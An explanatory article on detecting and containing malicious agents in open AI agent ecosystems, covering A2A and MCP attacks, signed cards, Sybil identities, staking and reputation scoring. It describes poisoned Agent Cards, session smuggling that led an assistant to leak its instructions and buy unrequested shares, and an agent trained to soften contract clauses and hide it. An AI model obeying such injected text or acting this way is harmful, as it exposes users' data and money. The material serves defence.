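# Detecting and containing malicious agents in open agent ecosystems: reputation, behavioural analysis, sandboxing and honeypot servers

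## Open agent ecosystems and the ways an agent can be malicious

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a file store, sending an email or placing an order, and carries them out through tools. An open agent ecosystem is a setting where anyone may publish such an agent, or a tool for agents, and anyone else may use it without knowing the publisher. A company's agent can then find outside help for a job in seconds, without anyone negotiating an integration beforehand. But that help may come from a publisher who intends harm.

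The two most important open standards here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent discover and call tools on a server. A2A, which Google published in April 2025, lets agents discover one another and exchange tasks.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives a supply contract in Portuguese and needs it in English. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its actions. The model only produces text, so when that text is a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input.

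The contract is on the company's document server, which the agent reaches through MCP. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides this connection into a host application (here the harness), a client inside it, and a server. The client requests a list of the functions the server offers. The purchasing agent finds a document-reading tool on the list, calls it and receives the contract.

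No tool inside the company translates legal Portuguese, so the purchasing agent searches a registry, a public list of agents, tools or skills. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a client agent (the one looking for help) queries the registry for an ability, and the registry returns matching Agent Cards. An Agent Card is a file with an A2A agent's name, description, network address, login requirements and list of abilities. The provider (the person or organisation that runs the agent) writes the card and publishes it at a fixed path on its own website. The protocol doesn't cover how a card gets into a registry or what anyone checks beforehand.

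The purchasing agent now reads the cards by adding their text to its model's input, next to the company's own instructions. It chooses a translation agent from a provider unknown to the company and sends it a message with the contract attached. The translation agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". If it needs more information, it changes the state to show that it needs input from the client. When it finishes, it returns the English text as an artifact, the protocol's word for a finished product. The purchasing agent compares the payment terms and the notice period with company policy, finds them acceptable and places the order.

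The company has by now given a confidential document to a stranger and based a purchase on the stranger's answer, possibly without any employee checking either step. An employee who did check could not have seen much, because the protocol assumes that the remote agent is opaque (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The client gets a card, a task number and a series of task states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

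The provider could have offered its translation ability as a skill instead. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. (An Agent Card also lists "skills", but these are just names, tags and sample requests.) The purchasing agent would then run a stranger's instructions and code with whatever permissions it has, rather than sending the contract out to a remote agent. Any malware in the skill would have those permissions too. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that researchers have found malware in hundreds of skills in one marketplace.

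### What counts as malicious

A malicious agent is an agent that somebody has built, instructed or taken over to harm those who deal with it. The definition depends on that person's aim, which is hard to infer from a result. Suppose the Portuguese contract requires ninety days' notice to cancel, but the English text says thirty, and the company signs believing it can leave quickly. There are at least five possible explanations for the discrepancy.

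| Case | How the notice period changed | Who intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious provider | The provider built the agent to favour suppliers who pay for the service | The provider |
| Hijacked honest agent | A glossary website that the agent consulted contained planted instructions | An outsider |
| Honest agent, malicious user | A dishonest buyer at the company asked for the change, to get the contract past colleagues | The user |
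| Faulty agent | The model misread the clause | Nobody |
| Misaligned agent | Training rewarded translations that customers accepted, and the model learned to soften unwelcome clauses | Nobody |

The definition covers the malicious provider, the hijacked agent and the agent with a malicious user, because in each case a person is using the agent to do harm. A hijacked agent counts as malicious only while the takeover lasts, and an honestly run agent only for the task in which its user misuses it. The definition excludes faulty and misaligned agents, although a misaligned agent can do the company as much damage as a malicious one and may also conceal it.

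*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, classifies attackers by their position. An attacker may be outside the system, controlling content or services the system uses; in the user's position; inside the system, controlling a member agent; or in the shared infrastructure. The infrastructure position adds a case missing from the table, in which the translation agent is honest but the registry is not. The scheme excludes faults and misalignment because every position assumes an adversary.

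An outside observer who sees only a single exchange can distinguish almost none of these cases. The observer sees a card, some messages, a few task states and an English text, and all five cases could produce exactly the same ones. A second translation would show that the text is wrong, but not why.

More evidence helps distinguish some causes. The company keeps its own outgoing messages, so it can check whether the instruction to alter the clause came from its own side. Repeated trials can separate random slips from errors that always favour the supplier, although a misaligned agent would also err in a consistent direction. A sudden change after months of good work suggests a takeover, but it fits equally well with a software update, or with a provider who behaved well until a contract made cheating worthwhile. Telling a hijacked agent from a malicious provider generally requires internal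 records that the provider controls. Separating malice from misalignment would require knowing how the developer trained and instructed the model.

Even identifying which agent caused harm is difficult with A2A's records. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) ran business tasks with three to eleven participants, one of them hostile, then asked a language model to name the culprit from the logs of the harmful runs. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of culprits found. The average score was 20% with A2A's native logs and 100% with added records of who selected whom, what arrived, which agent relied on it and what followed. The obstacle was therefore missing links between events, and a company that controls its own harness can record many of those links. However, the score measures only whether the model named the right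 agent, not whether it identified the agent's motive.

In practice, then, a client agent has to respond to what another agent does. The classification is useful afterwards, when somebody must decide whether to exclude a provider, warn it that an outsider has taken over its agent, block a user or replace a model.

### How the harm happens

An attack can begin before the client agent sends the contract. A forged card imitates the card of a reputable translation service but changes a detail, such as the network address, so that the contract goes to the wrong place. A poisoned card may carry the provider's true name and address, but its description contains a prompt injection, which is text planted for a model to read and treat as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's description through the same channel, as text. Keysight's *Agent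 Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates the attack on a travel booking. After reading a poisoned card, the client agent sent the traveller's name, travel details and payment card information to an outside address given in the card.

A card can also be malicious simply by overselling its agent. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a card written so that the model choosing among agents picks that agent for every task, which lets whoever controls it see all the traffic. MCP has the same weaknesses, because models also read tools' descriptions when choosing which to call.

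A2A does allow a provider to sign its card cryptographically. In the second part of the same developer's guide, Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but that the client must still decide whether the key holder deserves the contract.

An agent can also hide a harmful function behind a card that is accurate but incomplete. The translation agent might translate contracts well but also keep a copy of each one to sell to competitors. Formally, the set of things the agent can do includes something missing from the set its card declares. Inspecting the card will not reveal the difference. In this case, inspecting the reply will not either, because copying a contract leaves no trace in the English text, whereas the altered notice period could be found there.

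Longer conversations give a hostile agent more opportunities to attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The client agent opens a session with an ordinary request. While the task is in progress, the hostile remote agent sends extra messages over several turns, each of which can build on the client's previous answers. It then returns the result the client asked for. The user usually sees only that result, so nothing seems wrong.

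Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In both, the user asked for a summary of market news and received it. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant claimed that the job had extra requirements, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for.

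The translation agent could do the same. A translator could reasonably ask how the company usually words its termination clauses, and perhaps about similar contracts. It would have no good reason to ask the highest price the company would accept, but the earlier questions would make this look like one more clarification. Unit 42 points out that MCP servers usually answer isolated calls and keep no history, which makes this kind of gradual persuasion harder for them. It attributes the weakness to the trust that agents place in their partners, not to a flaw in A2A itself, and had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

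Finally, a component can change after the company has approved it. The company tests the translation agent in March, finds it accurate and puts it on the approved list, but in April the provider changes what the agent does. Unit 42 lists this "rug pull" as a threat to both protocols. If the company holds a copy of the component, such as a skill or a card, it can detect a change by comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. This check will not detect a change in the remote agent's own software, which can change while the card stays identical. A provider that is caught may also return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

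### How often the attacks work

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of attacks on A2A. The researchers took the sample system that the A2A project publishes for developers, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance and prepared 1,800 test tasks, 300 of them harmless. They tried six attacks and repeated four of them with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, placed between the user and the host.

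| Attack | What happens | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Near-copies of a genuine card compete with it | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | An agent with a benign card has hidden functions | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Many tasks stall while waiting for input and block the queue | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | A request sets agents refining each other's work without end | 100% | 66–73% |
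| Agent-side request forgery | A link in a task makes the remote agent fetch data from its own internal network | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | A returned document contains code aimed at the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

The ranges span the three domains. The hostile party differs from row to row. In request forgery, the user attacks the remote agent, so a translation provider also has reason to be wary of its customers.

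The failure rate for card spoofing depends heavily on how many fake cards the tester supplies. A client choosing at random between one genuine card and *k* fakes would pick a fake with probability *k*/(*k*+1), which is 75% for three fakes, 83% for five and 88% for seven. Li and colleagues measured 76%, 87% and 95%, so the models did no better than chance. In the main test, which offered about ten cards, random choice would fail roughly 90% of the time, so the models' average failure rate of 82% was slightly better than chance.

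The experiment also overstates the danger, because only one of the paper's nine methods for making a fake card changes the host in the agent's address. The others make small edits, such as swapping a letter for a Cyrillic look-alike or raising a version number. A client that chose one of those cards would still have sent its task to the genuine agent. The experiment does show that models on their own can barely tell a genuine card from a tampered one.

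The rows of 100% mainly reflect the sample system's lack of defences against these attacks. Script injection counted as successful once the document with the planted code reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran it. Capability cloaking is more troubling because the system never identified the cloaked agent as a problem, even though the agent was instructed to return figures inflated at least a hundredfold under a banner saying that all the data were fabricated. A subtler attack would presumably be at least as hard to detect. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

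Newer models are still vulnerable. Liu and colleagues tested agents running on three 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with 325 pairs of A2A tasks that differed only in whether one participant misbehaved. That participant had no stolen passwords or special access, much like the unknown translation provider. They also examined whether successful attacks changed the outcome of the task, a question mostly left open in *A2ASecBench*. On A2A, between 98% and 100% of attacks achieved their immediate aim, depending on the model, and 83% to 86% of those also changed the outcome.

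However, planted content can reach an agent without doing damage. On a rival standard, the Agent Network Protocol, it reached its target in 89% to 97% of trials but altered the outcome in only 7% to 19% of those, apparently because a later agent reinterpreted it or required proof before relying on it. The same model ran the agents and judged the outcomes, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles, and the results should be read with some caution. Still, the gap suggests that how the purchasing agent handles the English text matters about as much as which translator it chooses.

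All of this comes from laboratories, and there are still few public A2A agents. In July 2026, Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed the hosts listed in a large catalogue of software interfaces. 20,185 hosts answered, but only 65 providers served an Agent Card.

Agents from different owners have met in far larger numbers on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Meta agreed to buy it that March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents and 19 million comments there. Agents on the forum take strangers' comments as input, and Tran cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections in the first 72 hours, most of them the work of a single actor. The exposed database also showed that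 about 17,000 people owned some 1.5 million registered agents. This ratio shows how easily one party could pose as many, which is known as a Sybil attack, but it does not prove deceit, since people may run many agents for innocent reasons. It was often unclear whether an account belonged to an agent or to a human pretending to be one.

Four defences address these harms, and none requires knowing an agent's motive. Reputation systems collect records of an agent's past conduct from those who dealt with it. Behavioural analysis involves inspecting an agent's code and descriptions before it is admitted and monitoring its actions afterwards. Sandboxes restrict the files, network connections, credentials and actions available to whatever runs inside them. Honeypot agent servers are decoys with no real function, used to observe the attackers who approach them.

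## Agent identity and the cost of starting again under a new name

A translation provider that takes a bribe to shorten a notice period collects the bribe once. If the customer finds out and tells others, the provider loses work it would otherwise have had for years. Reputation can therefore deter misconduct, but only if somebody observes the misconduct, somebody records it against an identity that later customers can look up, the provider cannot easily abandon that identity, and the work it stands to lose is worth more than the bribe.

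A law firm meets these conditions fairly well, since it has an address, a licence and named partners. An agent in an open ecosystem may have only a cryptographic key, and its provider can make another key in less than a second.

### Observing and recording misconduct

Some of the harms described above leave the customer with nothing to report. A translator that secretly sells copies of contracts can still earn praise for its translations, and the praise brings it more contracts to copy.

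Reputation also depends on customers reporting the misconduct they notice. On the auction site eBay, users apparently held back negative comments for fear of getting one in return. After a mix-up, one buyer received a cheque for more than he had paid, with a request not to leave a bad comment. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, report both cases but set the problem aside by assuming in their model that everyone can see what every name has done. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, likewise assume that an agent which cheats always ends up with a worse record or a new name. Both works therefore describe reputation under favourable conditions, and the weaknesses they find would remain even if all misconduct were noticed.

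A complaint is also useless unless it attaches to something the next customer will recognise. For agents, that something is usually a key.

### What a signed card or an agent identifier proves

To sign an Agent Card, a provider generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. As Ghumare explains, the provider's software then puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that two copies of the same card always produce the same bytes. It signs those bytes with the private key and attaches the signature, usually with the web address where clients can fetch the public key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address.

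A forger can get round this by signing the altered card with his own key and giving his own web address for fetching the key, so that the signature is valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the client needs a policy on whose keys it accepts. The client also has to decide what to do with unsigned cards, because signing is optional. Signatures therefore help most with providers the client already knows. The purchasing agent in the earlier example was looking for a provider it didn't know, whose key would not be on any list of accepted keys.

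The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which is accurate only if "identity" means a key. A valid signature does not show who holds the key, how many other keys they hold, whether the card is true or what software runs at the address. It also does not show that other clients see the same card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes a server that can rewrite its card for each request and sign every version.

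An agent identifier is meant to outlast any one card. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe agent IDs as persistent credentials that travel with an agent's traffic and that others can verify cryptographically. They want governments to require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to adopt agent IDs, mainly because these operators currently have almost no records of agent activity. Agent IDs would help operators keep such records even without knowing who owns each agent. For example, a power company could link an agent's visits on Monday and Tuesday if the agent used the same credential on both days.

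*OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) gives a detailed design, though it is still a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Every agent has a key pair. To check an agent, a client gets a random number from the registry server and asks the agent to sign it within five minutes. A valid signature shows that the agent controls the key now, so an impostor cannot pass the check with just a copied card. The record may also state that the agent runs on Claude or GPT, or that it does customer support, but the draft forbids basing access decisions on these fields because nobody has verified them.

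The draft names each agent by hashing its public key into a fixed-length digest and keeping the first eight hexadecimal characters, which allows only about 4.3 billion names. Among 77,000 agents, two would more likely than not share a name by accident, and an impostor could generate keys until one produced a chosen agent's name. The draft's verification procedure avoids the problem by comparing the public key itself, but a reputation system that filed complaints under the short name could record them against the wrong agent.

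Revocation in the draft is permanent, but it applies to the identity, not to the person who created it. At the draft's simplest level, a developer creates an identity on their own computer without a server, so the owner of a revoked agent can create another identity the same way.

Gatta and colleagues call the key or account a protocol identity and the party that bears the consequences an economic identity. Their example is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It represents each agent by a token and lets clients attach public feedback to it. The token can persist for years, and the feedback stays visible, but the standard does not tie the token to a verified person or company. Holders can abandon a key when it is no longer useful to them, but a person whom a customer can sue or a prosecutor can charge remains answerable whichever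 key they used.

An identity can also pass to a new owner along with its record. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis on markets in which sellers trade names. An owner who can sell a good name has a reason to behave well until retirement, when they would otherwise have the least to lose by cheating. But the buyer acquires a record that someone else earned, and the next customer may not know that the name has a new owner.

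### One party can hold any number of keys

A whitewashing agent uses one identity after another, whereas a Sybil attacker uses many at once, for instance to review its own work or to pose as three independent translators who agree about a notice period. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions no large network could meet.

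He separates an entity, which is an actual party on the network, from an identity, which is the label it presents. A hash of a public key makes a good identity because nobody else can forge it and it lasts from one conversation to the next. But it cannot show that two identities belong to different entities. Without an authority, a client can learn that only by testing the identities itself or by asking others.

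A test has to demand something that one entity could not do alone. The client might give every identity a different computational puzzle and a time limit. If an attacker has ρ times the computing power of the weakest participant the client wants to admit, the attacker can pass as ρ identities. For agents, ρ could be enormous, since a puzzle easy enough for a hobbyist's laptop would let anyone renting a data centre pass as thousands of identities. The client also has to test all the identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of identities.

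Relying on others to vouch for newcomers fails more quickly. If a client accepts any newcomer vouched for by *q* accepted identities, then *q* colluding parties can vouch for as many fictitious newcomers as they like. If honest participants don't coordinate when they check newcomers, even one weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q* participants at a different time. In a network of 10,000 honest agents that requires five vouchers, this attacker could obtain 2,000 identities.

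An authority can close these gaps, and some systems implicitly rely on one. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. A2A relies on domain names in a similar way, because a provider publishes its card on its own website. However, although each domain name has only one owner, an owner can register many names for a few dollars a year each.

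Requiring more signatures does not solve this either. The IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), another unfinished draft, requires signatures from both an agent's owner and a separate policy authority, and has clients refuse a document if both signatures were made with the same key. This stops an owner from signing twice with one key, but clients still depend on whoever issued the certificates to have checked carefully that the two keys belong to different parties.

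*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity, and that in practice this takes a laborious manual or in-person check. In 2008, Ford and Strauss proposed doing this check at "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each leaves with one online persona, which need not reveal their name. In their view, accountability online usually suffers because identities are easy to throw away, rather than because people are anonymous.

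A limit of one identity per person makes more sense for providers than for agents, where it would block a developer who honestly runs hundreds. If one certificate covered all of a provider's agents, a fraud by any of them would count against the rest. A disgraced provider can register another company, so the issuer would still have to check who is behind each one. But registering a company takes more time and money than generating a key.

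### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

If a cheat can return as a newcomer, other people have reason to treat newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick worked out how badly, using a model in which players from a large population meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After every round a fraction α of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

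When names are permanent, the players can maintain nearly full cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because an offender can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. This works in theory, but one malicious player, or one honest player who makes a mistake, would then end cooperation for everyone.

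A convention of paying dues is more robust. Newcomers cooperate, and established players cheat them just often enough that a player who cheats and then starts again under a new name gains nothing. The loss per player is 1/(2 − α), roughly half the value of one round of mutual cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this removes about 5% of the benefit of full cooperation. A newcomer loses about twice the per-player figure, and the established players gain the difference.

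Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) does significantly better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Newcomers must bear nearly all the remaining distrust, though most of them have done nothing wrong. Starting everyone on small, low-stakes jobs would also deter cheats, but it wastes more because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

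I would not carry the 5% over to agents.

In this game, a player who cheats once gains at most the value of one round of cooperation. If a stolen contract is worth a hundred ordinary jobs, the dues have to be about a hundred times as large, and an honest newcomer may never earn them back.

Real markets already give newcomers worse terms in various ways. Established eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and in trades of cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation sent their card first. A new translation agent might have to work for less, or wait for payment until somebody has checked the text. Some agent designs treat newcomers less harshly than the theory recommends. Fane, for example, leaves any factor without data out of an agent's trust score, so a missing history does not in itself count against a newcomer.

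An entry fee for each new name would make the dues explicit, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats would also keep out poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. If a tenth of players leave each round, the fee has to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy cheat, while a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

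Newcomers can be welcomed from the start if they use names they cannot replace, because they have given up the option of returning with a clean record. Friedman and Resnick propose a scheme in which an intermediary issues each person one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each field of activity. Newcomers without one fall under suspicion. They compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the pseudonym. The applicant can then prove that the pseudonym is their only one without revealing to the intermediary which one it is. The scheme still relies on the intermediary to recognise the same person twice, which requires the laborious check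 described above.

### When a single act of cheating pays

Another remedy is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits in a footnote but prefer entry fees, because a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has cheated. Gatta and colleagues examine deposits in detail under the name "staking", with each agent depositing money in proportion to its business.

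Their simplest comparison covers one period and uses six quantities. The values in the last column are illustrative, not measurements. Each of κS and κR is a single symbol.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in the period | 1 |
| θ | Share of that value the agent can take by cheating | 0.5 |
| f | Fee the agent earns by honest work, as a share of v | 0.05 |
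| κS | Stake the agent deposits, as a share of v | 0 at first |
| κR | Fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating | 0.02 |
| a | Cost of tying up one unit of stake for the period, such as lost interest | 0.02 |

An agent that cheats takes θv, loses its stake κSv and pays κR to start again. An honest agent earns fv and bears the cost aκSv of having money tied up. Subtracting the honest result from the dishonest one shows that cheating pays within the period if

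[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

This leaves out what the honest agent spends on doing good work, which would make cheating look better still.

Suppose v = 1 stands for €1,000 of business. Without a stake, an agent that cheats takes €500, gives up a €50 fee and spends €20 on starting again, so it gains €430 (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.43). The stake needed to remove this gain is 0.43/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.439 of volume, or €439. Because the cost of starting again is fixed, on its own it deters this agent only when the business entrusted to the agent is worth less than about €44.

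The calculation assumes that the cheat always gets caught and loses the stake. If that happened only half the time, and the cheat paid to start again only when caught, the stake would have to be about 0.92. The stake must also reflect what the customer has put at risk, which can be far more than the price of the job. A competitor might pay thousands for a contract that cost €60 to translate, so a stake based on the €60 would not deter an agent from selling it.

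### Future income and the growing temptation

An agent that cheats also gives up future fees. The full model of Gatta and colleagues includes these through a discount factor β, the weight the agent gives to next period's income relative to this period's. The agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the depth of the record behind it, and customers bring more business when either improves. In each period, the agent compares what it can take now plus its expected future income after cheating with its fee now plus its expected future income after honest work.

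The model has a simple solution when reputations change very slowly. In the same example without a stake, suppose a new name attracts a hundredth as much business as the old one. If β is 0.95, a fee of 0.05 in every future period is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1 today, whereas cheating and starting again is worth about 0.49. The agent therefore stays honest, even though cheating looked attractive within the single period. If β is 0.85, the future fees are worth only 0.33 and cheating is worth 0.48, so the agent cheats.

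Gatta and colleagues link β to how often customers arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to be patient. A provider has less reason to be patient if it expects a better model to take its customers within months. The slow-change assumption also makes reputation look more effective than it is, because it gives a cheating agent no chance to rebuild. An agent loses less by abandoning its old name when a new one can win business quickly.

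A better reputation increases both the future fees the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal today. In the slow case without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), that is, when a single theft takes more from each unit of business than all the future fees on that unit are worth. This is true of the agent with β = 0.85. It works honestly until its business reaches about a tenth of the maximum and then cheats, so it would rob customers who chose it for its long, clean record.

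Whether cheating is worthwhile also depends on what happens to the old name. A provider that can keep using it, with a lower rating but the same long record, generally gains from cheating in more situations than one that has to start from nothing. The model fixes which of these happens, but a real provider could choose whichever was better for it. A marketplace would therefore have to make the old name nearly worthless without letting new ones gain trust quickly.

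Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, using values they chose themselves, with a baseline of θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and κR = 0.05. They measured the share of possible reputations at which cheating was the better choice, which is not a forecast of how many agents will cheat. This share generally fell as the stake rose and as agents gave more weight to the future. In one set of runs, with slow-changing reputations, β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, cheating was no longer the better choice at any reputation once the stake reached 0.3 of volume. The one-period formula would have required 0.61, so future income can roughly halve the stake needed. When reputations changed faster, the simple rules about who is tempted no longer held, and temptation rose with reputation in some ranges and fell in others. Nobody has yet fitted the model to data from a real agent market.

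### What staking costs honest agents

In the worked example, tying up a stake of 0.44 costs an honest agent about 0.009 per period. That is small compared with the business it handles but nearly a fifth of its fee of 0.05. Because the agent earns less from each additional customer, it also has less reason to spend money on attracting customers through good work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never raises the quality they choose to provide and may lower it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

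A stake can increase the temptation to cheat that it is meant to reduce. This happens to an agent with a lot of business when tying up money is expensive (a > 1 − β), because the stake then lowers the honest income that the agent would lose by cheating. In the slow case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a stays below f, but it could if the stake cost more than the fee. Marketplaces can reduce the cost by paying interest on stakes or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

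Staking also shares some of the drawbacks of entry fees. A well-funded fraudster can stake €439 for every €1,000 of business, while an honest developer without savings has to turn down the larger jobs.

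## How reputation scores are calculated

Suppose the purchasing agent finds three hundred customer reports about the translation agent it is considering. It can't investigate each one, and some may be false, so most reputation systems combine such reports into a score. The formula determines how far a liar can move the score and how long a theft affects it.

### Reputation and trust

Reputation here means a public record of an agent's past conduct, and trust means one party's decision to rely on the agent. Two clients can read the same record and decide differently, for example when one needs a press release translated and the other needs a confidential contract translated.

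Other writers use the terms "trust" and "reputation" differently. *DART* (Salehi-Abari and White), which describes a framework for testing attacks on reputation systems, quotes five definitions of trust, most of which treat it as a belief about the other party rather than a decision. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) treats reputation as subjective too, so an agent has a reputation only in somebody's eyes.

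In a badly designed reputation system, a high score can reflect popularity rather than better behaviour. In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, simulated a file-sharing network of 20 honest computers. When everyone downloaded from the computer with the highest score, one computer was on course to supply almost every download of the files it had, and it was a different computer in each run. Early downloads had raised its score, which brought it more downloads. When the computers instead chose at random, with better odds for higher scores, the busiest one supplied only 8% of the files.

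A certificate records that an examiner checked an agent against a standard on a certain date. A new agent with no customers can have one, but the certificate doesn't cover later changes to the agent's software.

### The beta score

Jøsang and Ismail count an agent's good reports, *r*, and its bad reports, *s*, and compute

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown probability of doing a job well, and a client with no evidence considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the client's beliefs follow a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value is. The formula gives the mean of that curve. This is the same as adding one imaginary good report and one bad one to the record and then taking the share of good reports, so an unknown agent starts at 0.5.

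Under the beta formula, a translator with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. A plain average would give 0.8, and it would give a perfect 1 to an agent with a single good report, which scores 0.67 under the beta formula. But the score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two good reports and no bad ones also give 0.75, although the curve is much wider. A client with a confidential contract to send would do better to ask for the counts *r* and *s*.

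If the translator creates ten identities and files a good report from each, its good reports rise to 18 and its score to 19/22, or 0.86. Ten false complaints from a rival would instead have lowered the score to 0.41. Jøsang and Ismail know of the problem, and describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. The beta score has no protection against false identities because its inventors assume that nobody can change identity.

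### Forgetting old reports

The beta model also represents each agent by one fixed probability of success (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). It therefore poorly describes agents whose behaviour changes, such as one that an outsider takes over or a provider who behaves well until a valuable contract arrives.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1. Whenever a new report arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by λ before adding it. With λ = 0.8, the newest report counts in full, the one before it counts 0.8 and the one before that 0.64. The order of the reports now affects the score, so the translator's eight good and two bad reports give 0.80 if the bad ones came first and 0.57 if they came last.

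With forgetting, an agent's score falls sooner when its behaviour worsens, but it also recovers sooner. Salehi-Abari and White describe a "con-man attack", in which an agent behaves honestly in several small dealings, cheats in a large one, rebuilds its record and cheats again. With λ = 0.8, the weights of all past reports never add up to more than 5, so a flawless agent scores at most 6/7 (0.86). One theft lowers its score to 0.71. If clients require 0.8 for large jobs, the agent needs only five good reports on small jobs to qualify again.

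Even if a system keeps every report, a single theft after a hundred good reports lowers the score from 0.990 to 0.981, which few clients would notice.

Jøsang and Ismail also propose weighting each report by the value of the transaction, which helps more. If the stolen contract counts as much as a hundred ordinary jobs, the same agent's score drops to 0.5, equal to that of an unknown agent. But somebody has to supply the right value. As with stakes, the fee for the job is a poor guide, and a system that used it would count the theft of a valuable contract as a minor complaint.

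### Discounting unreliable witnesses

A system can also give less weight to reports from doubtful sources. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reputation of whoever filed it. If the witness has *R* good reports and *S* bad ones of its own, its good report on somebody else counts as

2R/[3(S + 2) + 2R].

The table applies this to the ten false reports, assuming that the translator's original ten came from well-established customers and count in full.

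| Each false witness's own record | Weight of its report | Translator's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 3 good | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 good | Nearly 1 | 0.86 |

When ratings from identities with no record carry no weight, an attacker gains nothing by creating ten new identities. They can't build up records by praising one another, because that praise doesn't count either. Each must first do some real work for an established customer, which takes the attacker time. But the rule also excludes ratings from honest newcomers. If a company hires its first agent and loses a contract because of it, the company has no record, so its complaint would have no effect.

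The rule also treats good service as evidence of honest testimony, which attackers can exploit. In the collusion attack that Salehi-Abari and White describe, "enticer" agents deal honestly with a victim and then recommend their malicious partners. Because the enticers' own records are clean, their recommendations carry nearly full weight.

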